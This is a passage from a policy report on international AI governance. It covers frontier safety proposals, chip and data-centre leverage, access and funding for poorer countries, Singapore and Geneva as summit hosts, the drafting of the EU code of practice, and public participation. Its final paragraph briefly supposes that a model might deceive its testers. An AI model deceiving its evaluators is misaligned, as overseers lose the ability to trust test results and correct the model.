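The group's second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is closer to a frontier roadmap. It proposes joint work on model evaluation, verification, incident response, controls for agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for capability thresholds set in advance and a way for people to shut systems down. It does not propose a joint limit on the speed of development, and it does not cover military AI.

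The report also assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most were better at creating institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Countries could therefore set up a UN body fairly easily but have little information to report to it.

### What other countries can offer and what they want

Some countries without frontier developers have considerable bargaining power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need help from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Smugglers have sent Nvidia chips to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which could search shipments. Countries with spare land and electricity can host data centres on the condition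 that inspectors have access.

A large market also gives a government influence over developers. The EU has no developer that matches the leading American ones, but it can fine companies that sell there or order them to withdraw a model. A group of smaller countries could gain similar influence by recognising the same safety test, because a developer that failed it would lose its customers in all of those countries at once.

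In return, these countries want access to AI, the capacity to use and regulate it, and a share of what it earns. More than 150 countries have none of the large computing centres that AI work depends on, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency that Camelli and de Mooij cite. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

Rich countries can lose access too. In June 2026, just before a G7 summit, the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its best models. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto calls this a shock that made the other leaders reconsider their interests in regulating AI.

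The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good, because this assumption obscures who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. A school system that receives free chatbots may come to depend on a foreign company without teaching its pupils any better. A country that received money and training instead could decide for itself whether AI is the best use of them.

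How a model is shared also affects safety. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers if someone misuses it, but it can't recall parameters that people have downloaded. Receiving countries, however, worry that a foreign president might cut them off during an unrelated dispute. An agreement could let a board where both supplying and receiving countries vote suspend access, but only for breaches of published safety rules.

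A modest fund would not create new frontier developers. Suppose the leading companies together earned $300 billion a year and split 1% of it equally among the 118 countries outside existing initiatives. Each country would receive about $25 million, enough to buy roughly 800 H100 chips at 2025 prices, but not to pay for the electricity or staff to run them. Those chips would help universities and hospitals, but they are a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

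If AI made a few companies extraordinarily rich, poorer countries would want a larger share of the wealth. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level. Companies might accept one now because they don't know whether they will ever earn that much. But the promise would have to be legally binding, because the company that ended up owing the money would also have the most power to refuse to pay.

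### Singapore as a neutral host

Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China and has no frontier developer to protect. It has hosted difficult meetings before, including, in 2018, the first summit between an American president and a North Korean leader. Its main achievement in AI is the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

Staff from Huawei and Anthropic could both work on that text because they took part as individuals, but for the same reason, Singapore could not ask either company to carry it out. Singapore can, however, take ideas from such meetings to intergovernmental bodies. During the New Delhi summit, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, co-chaired a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments now linked to the OECD (GPAI, 2026). Singapore also belongs to the institute network, where testers could try out a method the scientists had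 recommended.

Singapore is a neutral country with its own interests as a major trading hub. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such cases test its neutrality, because the United States wants strict enforcement of US export controls and China objects to the controls themselves. Singapore can keep both sides' trust more easily if it enforces its own published rules than if it appears to enforce another country's.

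Switzerland will host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* announces that Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help to shape it. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, the Swiss were aiming for the second quarter. That would put the summit close in time to the UN Dialogue in New York. The hosts could divide the work between the two meetings. Frontier developers and testers would settle technical details in Geneva, and all governments would discuss access and incident warnings in New York.

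### Who wrote Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example so far of companies, scientists and civil society jointly drafting detailed rules for frontier models. The AI Act left many details to the code, such as how a developer should assess systemic risks. Drafting began in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, authors' groups and campaigners.

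The participants commented on drafts but did not vote on them. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts, then the final version in July 2025, about two months late. The European Commission and the member states then decided whether the code was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

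The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large companies had privileged access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly attended big online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on which ones should be answered. Civil society groups also objected when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every developer must assess to a list of optional ones. Authors and publishers thought the copyright rules were too weak.

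This does not prove that the companies got what they wanted, since Meta rejected the result. The chairs also had a good reason to meet developers separately, because only developers knew whether a proposed test was practical. But the chairs could have published minutes of those meetings and explained which changes came from them, so that others could respond.

Even with equal speaking time, the companies would have kept their main advantage, which was that they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code is useless without signatories, while a campaigner who walked out would only have caused the Commission some embarrassment. The best protection was the AI Act itself, since a company that doesn't sign the code still has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. Drafters of an international roadmap would have a weaker position, because no such law would apply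 to a developer that refused to sign.

### A real part for the public

People need a visa, travel money and a turn to speak to take part in a UN meeting. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups at Geneva asked for visa help for participants from the Global South and a share of the speaking slots. They want organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead and to accept contributions from people who don't get to speak. They also asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary, such as ones against mass biometric surveillance and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

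Participants in a follow-up session wanted to know how organisers choose the agenda and what happens to submitted comments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Without that information, a group can spend months on a submission and never learn whether anyone read it. The co-chairs of the New York meeting could publish each major proposal with a short reason for accepting or rejecting it.

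But organised groups don't necessarily speak for the public. Citizens' assemblies try to solve this by choosing ordinary people at random, giving them time with experts from several sides and asking them for a recommendation. An assembly of 99 citizens considered Ireland's ban on abortion. Parliament responded to its report by calling a referendum in 2018, in which two thirds voted to remove the ban from the constitution.

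An assembly would be better suited to questions of value than to technical ones. It could consider how long people would wait for new medicines in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, which companies and governments have no special authority to decide for everyone else. It would be a poor judge of whether a model can deceive its testers. Since no world referendum exists to follow the assembly, its influence would depend on governments promising beforehand to respond publicly to its recommendations by a fixed date.
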